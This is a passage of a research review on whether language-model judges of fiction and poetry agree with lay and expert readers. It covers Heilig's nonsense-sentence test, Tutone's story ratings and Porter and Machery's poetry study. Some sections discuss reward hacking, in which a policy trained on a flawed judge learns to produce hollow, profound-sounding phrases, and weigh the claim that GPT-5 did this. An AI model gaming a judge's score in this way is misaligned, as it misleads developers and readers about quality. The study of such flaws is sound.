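This appears at first to contradict Heilig. If a judge mainly rewarded fancy words and images, the first two edits should have lowered its scores sharply, but each lowered them by only about half a point. Simplifying the structure lowered DeepSeek's score nearly seven times as much as simplifying the vocabulary did, yet DeepSeek often praised the "precise vocabulary" of the good passages in its written reasoning. This mismatch is a reason not to rely on a judge's explanation of its own score, and it may help explain why turning on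 reasoning did not fix the GPT models.

The two results are compatible because Moëll's edits were all meant to simplify the passages, and none was designed to remove their meaning. His simplest version of the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, which begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings," is easy to follow. A judge could score all of his rewrites sensibly and still fail to notice when a more elaborate sentence is meaningless.

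The simplified Morrison also closely resembles Heilig's starting text in its short, flat statements. Across the five authors, the versions with every edit scored between about 2 and 5. If GPT also scores choppy prose low, Heilig's plain text would have started with a low score because of its sentence structure, and some of the later increase could have come from longer and more complex sentences rather than from Heilig's categories of words.

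Some of the originals also had little ornament to remove. Changing "spiteful" to "mean" only slightly simplifies an already restrained passage, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds "eschaton" and "cryptographic hash" to a description of a walk in the rain.

A smaller experiment in the same paper fits Heilig's result better. DeepSeek had recognized most of the famous literary passages, so Moëll wrote new ones that imitated five authors' styles with different characters and subjects. He considers the imitations worse than the originals. DeepSeek gave them 7.8 on average, against 9.3 for the originals, but the scores varied by author. The imitation of Morrison, which begins with a barn that remembers and holds screams in its beams, averaged 9.0, while the imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, a much plainer stylist, averaged 5.8.

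One would expect this pattern from a judge that overrates gothic imagery. But there was only one imitation of each author, and the Ishiguro passage may have been worse. A plain style may be harder to imitate well because it has fewer obvious features to copy.

Moëll's exact numbers need some caution too. His significance tests treat 25 scores as independent, although they come from only five passages scored five times each. The edits also overlap, since breaking up long sentences changes both rhythm and structure. For Fitzgerald, the rhythm and structure edits lowered the score by 5.4 and 6.2 points, which together exceed the ten-point scale. With QwQ, losing the author's voice lowered scores more than all the edits combined, but the voice average leaves out Fitzgerald because one request failed. Moëll collected no human ratings, so nobody knows whether readers would have objected to the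 same edits.

The results for Heilig's sentences don't extend to every model judge or all machine-written prose. In *SAGE* (2026), an automated judge scored stories on three aspects of literary quality, including how they represent emotion. Canonical stories averaged 4.02, pulp fiction 3.85 and stories by language models 2.83. The gap between canonical and pulp fiction wasn't statistically significant, and the machine-written stories scored clearly below both. Fame may have raised the canonical stories' scores, but it is a less likely explanation for the pulp fiction's. However, *SAGE* compared whole stories, and a judge that ranks those well can still overrate a meaningless sentence.

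### Did GPT-5 learn to write for a judge?

In August, Heilig also argued that GPT-5's own fiction was full of impressive phrases that didn't make sense. He attributed this to OpenAI optimizing the model to write what other language models rate highly rather than what people find coherent.

This could well be true. Baldo and colleagues' training run produced hollow, profound-sounding dialogue, so a judge's score can encourage something similar. But a flaw in a judge shows only that GPT-5's training could have exploited it. Showing that it did would also require evidence that OpenAI used a judge with this flaw to score fiction, that GPT-5 sometimes wrote such phrases during training, and that the scores made them more common.

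Testing GPT-5 as a judge doesn't establish what scored its own stories during training. Its ratings reflect its preferences after training, while the judge that scored its stories must already have been in use before then. GPT-5 may instead have picked up this style for some other reason and then given high scores to writing that resembles its own, a form of self-preference.

Outsiders could check part of this by giving Heilig's passages to models released before GPT-5 and seeing whether those models also overrate them. They could also ask readers to mark the incoherent phrases in stories by GPT-5 and its predecessors, without telling them which model wrote what. If the older models overrated nonsense and GPT-5 wrote more of it than they did, Heilig's explanation would look much stronger. Direct proof would require the judges and intermediate versions of GPT-5, which only OpenAI could supply.

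Heilig also warned that the problem could pass from one generation of models to the next, since AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work. He found it in successive versions of GPT-5, as his theory predicts, but it could also have persisted because OpenAI reused much of the same training data or didn't try to fix it.

How often a model writes a certain kind of phrase also matters, just as the frequency of loopholes mattered in Lyu and colleagues' math experiments. A story-writing model probably produces few passages as extreme as the one about the eschaton. It is much more likely to write a single odd image, such as the whispering photons, in an otherwise readable story.

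In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six language models plan stories by choosing from 200 possible narrative constraints, and the models consistently put style first. This suggests that a policy would produce plenty of stylistic flourishes for its judge to reward, some of them probably empty, though it doesn't show that models prefer nonsense.

So such training would most likely produce a coherent story with some flashy but meaningless phrases, which critics call eyeball kicks. Readers might mind these less than Heilig's extreme examples, or might not notice them at all. His examples expose the flaw well, but they aren't representative of what a trained model would write.

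### Would people do any better?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, was not involved in the research. He told AFP that the effect could "short circuit" an AI's judgment, but that it wasn't clear to him that humans are so different. He said almost all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots. He still saw a danger where AI works with little human oversight, such as at academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

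Shevlin is surely right that people have blind spots, but for the dispute over reward hacking, it matters whether they have this one. If lay readers overrate nonsense as much as a model judge does, the judge predicts their ratings well. If people have entirely different weaknesses, the comparison doesn't justify the judge's ratings.

The best-known evidence that people have a similar weakness comes from psychology. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences with no discernible meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked people how profound the sentences were. Many people saw some profundity in them, and those who relied more on intuition tended to see more.

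Pennycook's findings support Shevlin's reply. People, too, can give a sentence credit because it sounds deep, and Pennycook's participants did so without having been trained on a judge's score.

Still, the experiment differs from Heilig's. Pennycook and colleagues asked about profundity, and a sentence can seem profound without seeming well written. Their sentences were also short and calm, and used familiar words. A lay reader who accepts "wholeness" may well give up at "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus". GPT has encountered all these words many times and has no such difficulty, so rare words might raise its ratings but put off a lay reader.

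Even if people rated Heilig's nonsense higher than his plain text, the size of the difference would matter. Suppose lay readers gave the plain text a 3 and the nonsense a 4, while the model gave them a 3 and an 8. Both would have overrated the nonsense, but training on the model's scores would push much harder toward nonsense than lay readers' ratings could justify.

People also differ from one another more than copies of the same model judge do. A panel of readers would include skeptics, whose low ratings would reduce the average reward for an empty phrase, while a single model judge applies much the same taste to every story in a training run.

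A preference reward model could have learned its weakness from the people whose choices trained it, if they were reading quickly and liked phrases that sounded deep. Collecting more choices of the same kind would then reinforce the problem. Asking people to explain what a passage means before they rate it, or to rate it again after a second reading, would help more.

Heilig's sentences would be easy to test on people. Lay readers and experts could rate the plain passage, an ornate version that makes sense, and the nonsense, without knowing their sources. If lay readers rated the nonsense lowest and GPT didn't, the model would have a flaw that popular taste couldn't explain. If lay readers rated it highest, a developer who wanted to please them would have to decide whether to trust that first reaction.

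## The same stories rated by people and by a model judge

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had readers and a model judge rate the same 200 stories, half written by people and half by AI. The judge rated the AI stories higher on every measure, while readers rated the two sets almost the same. It is less clear how much of this disagreement was bias toward AI.

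### Who wrote, read and judged the stories

The human stories were a random sample of hobbyists' work from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Five models available in late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote 20 stories each from a separate sample of the forum's prompts.

The readers were 115 volunteers, who gave 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story. They included professors, students and people outside universities, and nearly two thirds had a degree. The paper doesn't report how many had studied literature or writing, so they were probably mostly lay readers. The judge was Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. Readers and judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 on the same 11 dimensions, with the authorship hidden.

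Llama scored each of the 11 dimensions in a separate conversation, because its scores had tended to move together when it gave them all at once. It received the story but not the writing prompt, so its scores for "usefulness" are hard to interpret. By definition, that dimension depends on whether the story fits the request.

A bigger complication is that the judge and the readers may have seen different texts. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in English or Italian. Gemini translated the human stories into Italian, and each AI model translated its own. The paper doesn't report how many people read the translations or which version Llama scored. If Llama read the English originals, it saw the Reddit writers' typos and clumsy sentences, which Gemini may have tidied up for Italian readers. That could explain part of the disagreement.

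### How strongly did the judge favor AI?

Readers' ratings differed significantly on only two of the 11 dimensions, both in favor of AI. They gave AI stories 3.50 for authenticity, compared with 3.27 for human stories, and 3.54 for elaboration (richness of detail), compared with 3.17. The authenticity result is less certain, because if the dimensions were independent and there were no real differences, at least one result that strong would turn up about a quarter of the time.

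The judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 dimensions, and on six of them it gave every AI story a 5. The table shows the average score for AI stories minus the average for human stories. The last column shows the largest gap possible, given the judge's scores for the human stories.

| Dimension | Readers' gap | Judge's gap | Largest possible gap for judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 | 0.58 |
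| Effectiveness | +0.16 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 | 0.57 |
| Flexibility | +0.19 | +0.64 | 0.66 |
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 | 0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 | 0.23 |
| Usefulness | +0.09 | +0.54 | 1.47 |
| Value | +0.18 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

Readers and the model judge both rated the AI stories higher on overall creativity, by almost the same amount, but only the judge's gap was statistically significant. The judge gave nearly every story a 5, whereas readers' scores varied so much more that their true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.36. This difference in significance therefore doesn't show that the judge favored the AI stories more than readers did.

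The matching gaps don't rule out a flaw in the judge either, because its scores for the human stories were already near the top of the scale. It gave them 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so it couldn't have rated the AI stories more than 0.10 higher. The top of the scale also limited the judge's gap on elaboration, the only other dimension where its gap was smaller than the readers'.

The judge's gap was larger than the readers' on the other nine dimensions. Averaged over all 11, it was 0.40, against 0.14 for readers. Subtracting the readers' gap from the judge's gives an estimate of the judge's bias, much as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment of the same texts. The judge's estimated excess preference for AI is 0.55 points on novelty, about zero on creativity and 0.26 on average. These figures are rough because a point from a judge that gives mostly 5s may not mean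 the same as a point from a reader who gives mostly 3s.

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference self-preference, but Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so the term must mean a preference for machine-written text in general. The judge may also have been reacting to real faults in the amateur writing. On fluency, which includes grammar, it scored the machine and amateur stories three times as far apart as readers did, which would be expected if it saw mistakes that the translations removed.

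The two groups of writers had different prompts, but both sets were drawn at random from the same forum, so neither group should have had much better prompts on average. Even if one did, the judge and the readers rated the same 200 stories.

### Did the judge rank stories as readers did?

A judge can overrate AI stories and still be useful in training. If it gave every AI story an extra half point, the training program would remove that half point by subtracting the group's average score. It matters more whether the judge ranks stories as readers do.

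Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the human stories, the judge's highest tau was 0.31, for elaboration. Leaving ties aside, it agreed with readers on about 66% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For creativity, tau was 0.23, or about 62% of pairs. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's scores were essentially unrelated to how surprising readers found the stories.

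This is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the gap between human and AI stories. People wrote all the stories in this comparison, so a general preference for machine-written text can't explain the mismatch.

But some of the disagreement comes from the readers' scores, because an average of two or three ratings is a noisy measure of what readers think. If any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.3, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average reader's opinion of each story would correlate at only about 0.7 with an average of 2.2 ratings. The paper doesn't report how well its readers agreed with one another, so it isn't clear how far the judge fell below the achievable maximum.

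*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) shows how low that maximum can be. Three people rated 200 stories on qualities such as logic and completeness. On average, each person's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.44 with the median of all three, while two smaller open judges reached 0.25 and 0.30. (Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's tau on the same data.) Gemini had a slightly easier target, since a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. Still, it predicted readers' opinions about as well as another reader could, so the weak agreement in Tutone's experiment may be partly due to the choice of Llama.

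But a stronger judge doesn't solve the problem for every quality. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had five people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate the same 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the models' ratings and the people's.

| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
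|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Attractiveness, which covers beauty and how engaging a text is, comes closest to measuring whether a text pleases readers, and the models were nearly useless at rating it. Showing them scored examples, combining several models' ratings or having them debate didn't reliably help. The texts were single sentences in Persian, which are a hard test, so model judges may well do better on English stories.

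The drop in agreement on creativity for AI texts is worrying because a judge used to train a policy scores only AI texts. Tutone's experiment provides little evidence about this, since Llama gave every AI story the same score on six dimensions, including creativity. A judge that gives every story a 5 doesn't rank them, so in training every story would have an advantage of zero and the policy would learn nothing from the scores.

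Model judges are much better at telling which writers are good overall than which individual stories are good. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) compared model and human ratings of 1,056 stories written from r/WritingPrompts prompts. Models and people ranked the writing systems very similarly when each system's scores were averaged over all its stories, but their agreement on individual stories was only moderate to weak. Averaging cancels many of the errors on single stories, so a judge can be good enough for a leaderboard but unreliable as a reward. Training rewards individual stories by a single model, which are much harder to tell apart than the work of a good system and a bad one.

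### Readers like predictable text too

A common explanation for model judges' preference for AI stories is that AI prose is predictable and language models score predictable text highly. Researchers measure predictability with *perplexity*, which is lower for more predictable text. A perplexity of 20 means that a model was, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely options.

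In Tutone's experiment, the judge gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all 11 dimensions. The link was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity. Rating less predictable stories as less original is odd, though a story can be hard to predict because it is confused.

Readers also tended to give lower ratings on nearly every dimension to stories with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable prose. The correlations were weak, at −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration, but they suggest that a model judge's preference for predictable prose at least partly matches readers' taste.

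The judge may also be following quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the researchers paired stories by one small model so that one was usually less predictable than the other, sometimes because they had raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The two authors read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a clock that was a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. Eight pairs and two readers aren't much evidence, but a judge would have been right to mark those three stories down.

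The preference may still be stronger in model judges than in people. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), models rewarded low-perplexity (more predictable) answers to chatbot questions more strongly than human raters did, whether or not the judge had written them. The researchers concluded that self-preference might be a preference for familiar text. Later work suggests familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio that is above 1 when judges favor their own answers. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was still 1.48 for coding and 1.03 for health questions. Neither experiment involved fiction.

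Predictability also seems to affect the judge's scores less when all the stories are by AI. When Tutone and colleagues looked only at the AI stories, the link between the judge's scores and perplexity nearly vanished and turned slightly positive. This is weak evidence because the judge's scores for those stories hardly varied, but it gives no reason to think that training a model on this judge's scores would make its prose more and more predictable.

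### Model judges sided with non-experts

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) better tests whose taste model judges resemble, because it collected ratings from experts and non-experts separately. It asked 60 people and 60 models to write a story of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoided the obvious plot. Removing unsuitable stories left 431.

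The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so they had less literary training than an editor or novelist. The non-experts were 96 people recruited online, who rated 273 of the stories. The model judges were GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The table shows average creativity ratings out of 5.

| Raters | Human stories | AI stories | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
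| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.19 |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages.)

The model judges and the non-experts both rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones. Their ratings of the human stories were almost identical, but the judges rated the AI stories 0.6 points higher than the non-experts did. The judges therefore matched lay readers' preference but overstated it by about half. These experts preferred the human stories, and measured against their ratings, the judges' bias toward AI stories was 3.1 points. A bias toward their own models' writing can't explain much of this, since only eight of the 60 AI writers were GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

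Ismayilzada and colleagues also looked for features that predicted each group's ratings. Stories with more distinct words got higher ratings from non-experts and model judges (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.42) but not from experts (0.03). Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed from the others written for the same three words (0.56), while non-experts and model judges rated those stories lower (−0.32 and −0.58).

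Non-experts and model judges may like wordy, conventional stories, or they may prefer AI stories for some other reason, such as better grammar. Either preference would produce a similar pattern, because the AI stories were wordier and more alike than the human ones, and the calculation didn't account for who wrote each story. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to check whether wordier stories also did better among the AI stories alone.

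A story can also have many distinct words because it is long rather than ornate. The AI stories did contain more adjectives, though, and some were plainly ornate. In one that the experts rated highly, an abandoned fuel pump is a "silent sentinel to a bygone era". Their favorite human story for the same words has Vin Diesel correcting someone's weightlifting technique at a gym.

Non-experts correctly identified the author as human or AI 81% of the time, compared with 94% for experts and 71% for the model judges. Non-experts said that "lots of pointless adjectives", wordiness and a lack of feeling helped them spot AI stories. Yet as a group they rated AI stories well above human ones for creativity. They may have thought that creative writing is supposed to sound elaborate, even if they didn't much enjoy it. The researchers asked about creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, but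 not about enjoyment.

Each expert read all 431 stories, while a non-expert read about 14 on average, so repetition may have affected the experts' ratings more. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and "in the heart of a" another 20. Someone who reads hundreds of these stories will soon tire of magical shops and bustling cities, whatever their training. The experts also recognized nearly all the AI stories, so a dislike of AI could have lowered their ratings. A fairer comparison would give experts and non-experts the same number of stories.

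Non-experts here strongly favored AI stories, while Tutone's readers hardly did. This is puzzling because Tutone's AI stories came from much newer models. Part of the explanation may be that hobbyists who choose to post fiction on Reddit probably write better stories than people recruited online to write five sentences around three words. One of the human stories that experts rated lowest described asking a friend how to post a letter.

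Weak human writing can't be the whole explanation, though. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten stories that had placed in a flash fiction competition. They had GPT-4o extract each story's premise and write a new story of the same length from it, which also solved the problem of different prompts. Readers recruited online enjoyed the AI version more in 67% of 505 choices. A modest preference is easier to detect when readers choose between two stories on the same premise than when they rate unrelated stories separately. Tutone's readers may have had a similar preference that went undetected because each story received only about two ratings.

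## AI poems that non-experts rated above famous poets

Klinge and colleagues' readers preferred AI stories to good amateur ones. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery found that lay readers rated poems by ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, above work by some of the best-known poets in English. The experiment shows that a large group of lay readers liked plain, regular verse. It included no model judge, so it can't show that any judge's scores were right.

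### Fifty real poems and fifty imitations

The ten poets span more than six centuries, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, who was born in 1978. The others are Shakespeare, the 17th-century satirist Samuel Butler, Byron, Dickinson, Whitman, T. S. Eliot, Plath and Ginsberg. Porter and Machery took five poems by each from an online database, skipping each poet's ten most popular poems and any of 30 lines or more. They then asked ChatGPT to write a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, without giving it any feedback.

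In the first experiment, 1,634 people recruited online each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and guessed whether a person or AI had written each. They were right in 46.6% of the 16,340 guesses, slightly worse than chance. They were more likely to call an AI poem human than a real one. Of these readers, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, but the more experienced readers did no better.

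A few of the AI imitations contained lines by the poets themselves. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, points out that one "Chaucer" poem was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and that one "Dickinson" poem began with a stanza of hers. A reader who said a human wrote the "Chaucer" poem would have been marked wrong. But each poem accounted for only about 1% of the guesses, so these cases can't explain the overall result.

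For the second experiment, Porter and Machery recruited 696 other people, who all rated the same ten poems. There was one poem for each poet, and five were real while five were AI imitations. Readers scored overall quality and 13 specific qualities from 1 to 7. Porter and Machery told one group that the poets had written all the poems, told another that AI had, and gave a third no information about authorship.

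The AI poems scored higher on 13 of the 14 qualities, including beauty, imagery and profundity, with no clear difference on originality. They led by 1.05 points on overall quality and by 1.17 on rhythm, the largest gap.

Labels also affected ratings, as they do for fiction. Readers who thought AI had written the poems rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower than readers who thought poets had, regardless of the real author. Ratings from readers who knew nothing about authorship are the best guide to what people like in the poems themselves. In a reanalysis in *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), these readers rated the AI poems 5.30 and the human poems 4.18.

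All five AI poems were rated above all five human poems on overall quality. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 252, so the gap between these two sets of poems is probably not due to chance. But ten poems is a small set, and five other human poems might have done better. The set included either a real poem or an imitation for each poet, so nobody compared a real Whitman poem with an imitation of one.

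### Why readers preferred the AI poems

Porter and Machery think the AI poems won because they were easier to understand. The Plath imitation is about sadness and the Whitman imitation is about the beauty of nature, and both subjects are clear on a first reading. One of the human poems was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", which satirizes a newspaper that no longer exists, compares its readers to a field of corn and mentions a 17th-century French moralist. People without the time or interest to work through a poem like that will tend to prefer one with a clear mood and theme.

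This could also explain the wrong guesses. Readers expected to like human poems more, so they took their enjoyment of an AI poem as a sign that a person had written it. When a human poem confused them, they thought a machine had written it and failed to make sense.

Readers' comments support this. They used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. In the second experiment, once Porter and Machery accounted for how highly readers had rated each poem, the AI poems were no longer more likely to pass as human. Chen and colleagues found that each extra rating point went with an 11.5-point rise in the percentage of readers who thought a person had written the poem. The influence could also run the other way. Readers gave their ratings before their guesses, but they could already have suspected that a person wrote a poem and enjoyed it more for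 that reason.

Simplicity may be only part of the explanation. In the full set of 100 poems, 89% of the AI poems rhymed on every line, compared with 40% of the human poems. The ratings differed most on rhythm, so readers may have enjoyed the rhyme and steady beat as much as the clear meaning. Porter and Machery didn't vary these features separately, which would require obscure poems that rhyme and clear poems that don't.

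Neither explanation suggests that ordinary readers like ornate prose. Davis found much easier vocabulary in the AI poems than in the real ones, and no literary or historical allusions or original metaphors. Rhyme and meter are a kind of decoration, but they are very different from the piled-up similes that critics complain about in AI fiction. Readers who thought the real poems made no sense also seem unlikely to enjoy Heilig's sentence about the eschaton.

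A developer could cite this experiment as modest evidence that ordinary readers like clear, conventional AI stories, allowing for the difference between poems and stories, but not as evidence that they like the ornate stories a model judge may reward.

### Were the human poems a fair choice?

Davis mainly objects that the word "indistinguishable" is misleading. He proposes a simple rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of both the AI poems and the human poems. He thinks readers did badly because they had the wrong idea of what AI poems look like, and he expects that seeing five examples of each kind would have fixed this.

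That is a good objection to the claim about recognition, but it doesn't affect the finding about what readers liked. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of the preference. He thinks the real Whitman is incomparably better than the imitation, but says that preferring the "cheery, shallow" one may be perfectly reasonable. He also thanks Porter and Machery for their encouraging feedback on his critique, so the disagreement seems mostly about the paper's title and the headlines that followed.

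Davis's point about the choice of poets matters more here. He describes the real poems as "difficult and spiky" and suspects that Longfellow, Tennyson, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better with the same readers. Leaving out each poet's most popular poems made readers less likely to recognize the work, but it probably also removed some of the poems they would have liked most. In the first experiment, four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which most people can't read comfortably.

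The experiment therefore shows only that these readers preferred simple AI poems to fairly difficult human ones. They might well have rated accessible human poems above ChatGPT's. A fairer test would match the poems for difficulty.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) argued instead that people's poor taste doesn't make the result much less important. This is right if the question is what the public will happily read. But it doesn't answer the objection about the choice of poems, which applies whether or not the readers had good taste.

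### A minute per poem

Porter and Machery paid readers in the second experiment $2.00, which they report as $11.99 an hour. At that rate, readers had ten minutes for ten poems, or one minute to read each poem and answer at least 15 questions about it. Even with no time spent reading, that leaves about four seconds per question. Readers could take in a rhyme about sadness in a minute, but not an unfamiliar poem by Eliot.

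These ratings are first impressions, and it isn't obvious whether they reflect flawed judgment or taste. A reader can be wrong that Eliot's poem makes no sense and still have enjoyed the imitation more. If a developer wants to please people who read a poem once, that enjoyment is what counts, but it is a poor guide to what those people would prefer after some thought.

An easy way to test how far haste explains the preference would be to have the same readers rate the poems again a week later, with a short note explaining the allusions. If the real poems then rated as well as the AI poems, the first ratings would have reflected a lack of time and information, and if not, these readers prefer simpler poems.

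English teachers argued about readers' preferences in poetry long before AI. In the 1920s, the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without the poets' names. The students tended to prefer the less complex and less admired poems, according to Poetry Foundation's *once more into the steel cage* (2012). Richards considered this a problem and tried to change English teaching to fix it. A later writer, Rooney, got a similar result but was less troubled by it.

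Richards's students liked simplicity, but in George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, they also gave quite a lot of praise to a piece of "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes and received a sonnet by John Donne coldly. Readers who like accessible verse can evidently like overblown verse too, so Porter and Machery's result doesn't prove that lay readers dislike ornament either.

### Original poems beside spoiled copies

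Allan Abbott and Marion Rex Trabue had already turned the question into a test, *Exercises in Judging Poetry* (1921). For each of thirteen passages of verse, readers had to pick the best of four versions, the original and three parodies, as Holmes (1957) describes in *The construction and evaluation of a test of the appreciation of poetry*. Many of the parodies made the feeling gushing or insincere, and a group of poets, critics and professors had agreed that the originals were better.

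Ninety university seniors training to teach English took the test in the 1920s. They picked the original about 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rest of their choices, nearly half, were deliberately spoiled versions. Some of the passages were well known, so the students may have done better because they recognized a few.

A later test by Rigg, in *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry*, compared readers with different amounts of training. Each of its two forms had 40 pairs, each with a passage by a recognized poet and a parody that Rigg had written to be worse. The table shows the median number of originals chosen, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

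| Readers | First form | Second form | Originals chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school students | 20.4 | 21.3 | 51–53% |
| College undergraduates | 25.5 | 26.1 | 64–65% |
| Experts | 36.7 | 35.6 | 89–92% |

The typical high school student did hardly better than chance. Rigg's students had almost no overall preference, whereas Porter and Machery's readers clearly preferred the AI poems. The parodies may have been worse poems than ChatGPT's. Rigg wrote "My love is very beautiful, as beautiful as night" to match Byron's "She walks in beauty like the night", while ChatGPT began one of its Byron imitations with Byron's own line.

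The experts' scores are less impressive than they look. Rigg had used expert opinion to confirm which passage in each pair was better, which made experts more likely to score well. They would also have recognized more of the poems, as Holmes says of well-read students. A student editorial of the time, *A Question of Standards*, complained that Abbott and Trabue's test proved only the extent of a person's education. But training didn't fully determine scores, since a quarter of Rigg's high school students beat the average undergraduate.

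Both tests counted expert preferences as the correct answers. Training a model on the high school students' choices would have done almost nothing to make it write like Byron rather than Rigg.

### Newer models and better-trained readers

Lay readers also preferred AI verse written by a newer model. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 add a stanza to existing Czech poems. They showed 126 people either the AI stanza or the real next stanza, without saying which. Readers correctly identified the author as AI or human 45.8% of the time, almost the same as in Porter and Machery's experiment. They rated the AI stanzas higher for liking, at an average of 2.0 against 1.4 for the human ones on a five-step scale.

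Some of the poems were contemporary verse, and others were nonsense verse, a popular Czech genre full of invented words and wordplay.

| Rating | Contemporary, AI | Contemporary, human | Nonsense, AI | Nonsense, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 2.49 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Rhymes | 1.08 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| Imaginative | 2.30 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.25 |

In contemporary verse, readers thought the AI stanzas made more sense, rhymed more and were more imaginative than the human ones. In nonsense verse, the two were about equal on sense and rhyme, and the AI stanzas no longer led on imagination. This fits Porter and Machery's explanation, but sense and rhyme again varied together, so the result doesn't show which one readers cared about. Human stanzas taken from the middle of a poem may also have been hard to follow on their own, which would have lowered their ratings. Only eight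 readers described their background in poetry as professional.

Two experiments in 2026 used readers who knew more about literature. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry, using workshop-style criticism. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read some of its poems alongside work by established poets. They attributed 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to a person, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, tested 16 people who knew English poetry on poems by three open models and by humans. These readers correctly identified 45.4% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The human poems came from social media, personal archives and literary websites, so the difficulty of the classics can't explain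 these mistakes.

But neither experiment shows which poems the readers thought were better. Someone can believe a person wrote a poem and still think it's bad, just as Ismayilzada's non-experts usually recognized the AI stories and still rated them higher. Tohar's team had also shaped the model's style for months and chosen which poems to test, so their result is weak evidence of what a model writes without that help.

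Some evidence suggests that specialists notice faults that other readers miss. *Chinese Poetry Generation with Planning based Neural Network* (2016) tested a much older system on 36 well-educated readers and four specialists in Chinese literature. The researchers concluded that ordinary readers found its poems close to human quality, but the specialists saw obvious shortcomings. Four specialists is a very small sample, however.

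*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) comes closest to comparing experts with a model judge. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored 150 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, written by the models Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma. Model judges had rated the three about equally, but the scholars rated Qwen's poems far higher than the others. The scholars also found that Gemma's poems broke the form's rules of sound and meter, which the model judges had not penalized. On Qwen's poems, the judges' scores had no significant correlation with the scholars' on any of five dimensions, although a sample of 50 poems could easily miss a weak correlation.

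Training a policy on those judges would do little to teach it the rules. The scholars would object, but lay readers who don't know the rules might never notice. This is untested, because nobody asked lay readers to rate these poems.

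## AI short stories that general readers rated above human ones

In one experiment, general readers also rated short stories by ChatGPT above human ones. The gap was much smaller than for poems and came from only six stories, so it is weak evidence about fiction in general. The experiment gives clearer evidence that ratings depend partly on who readers think wrote a story.

### One story per reader

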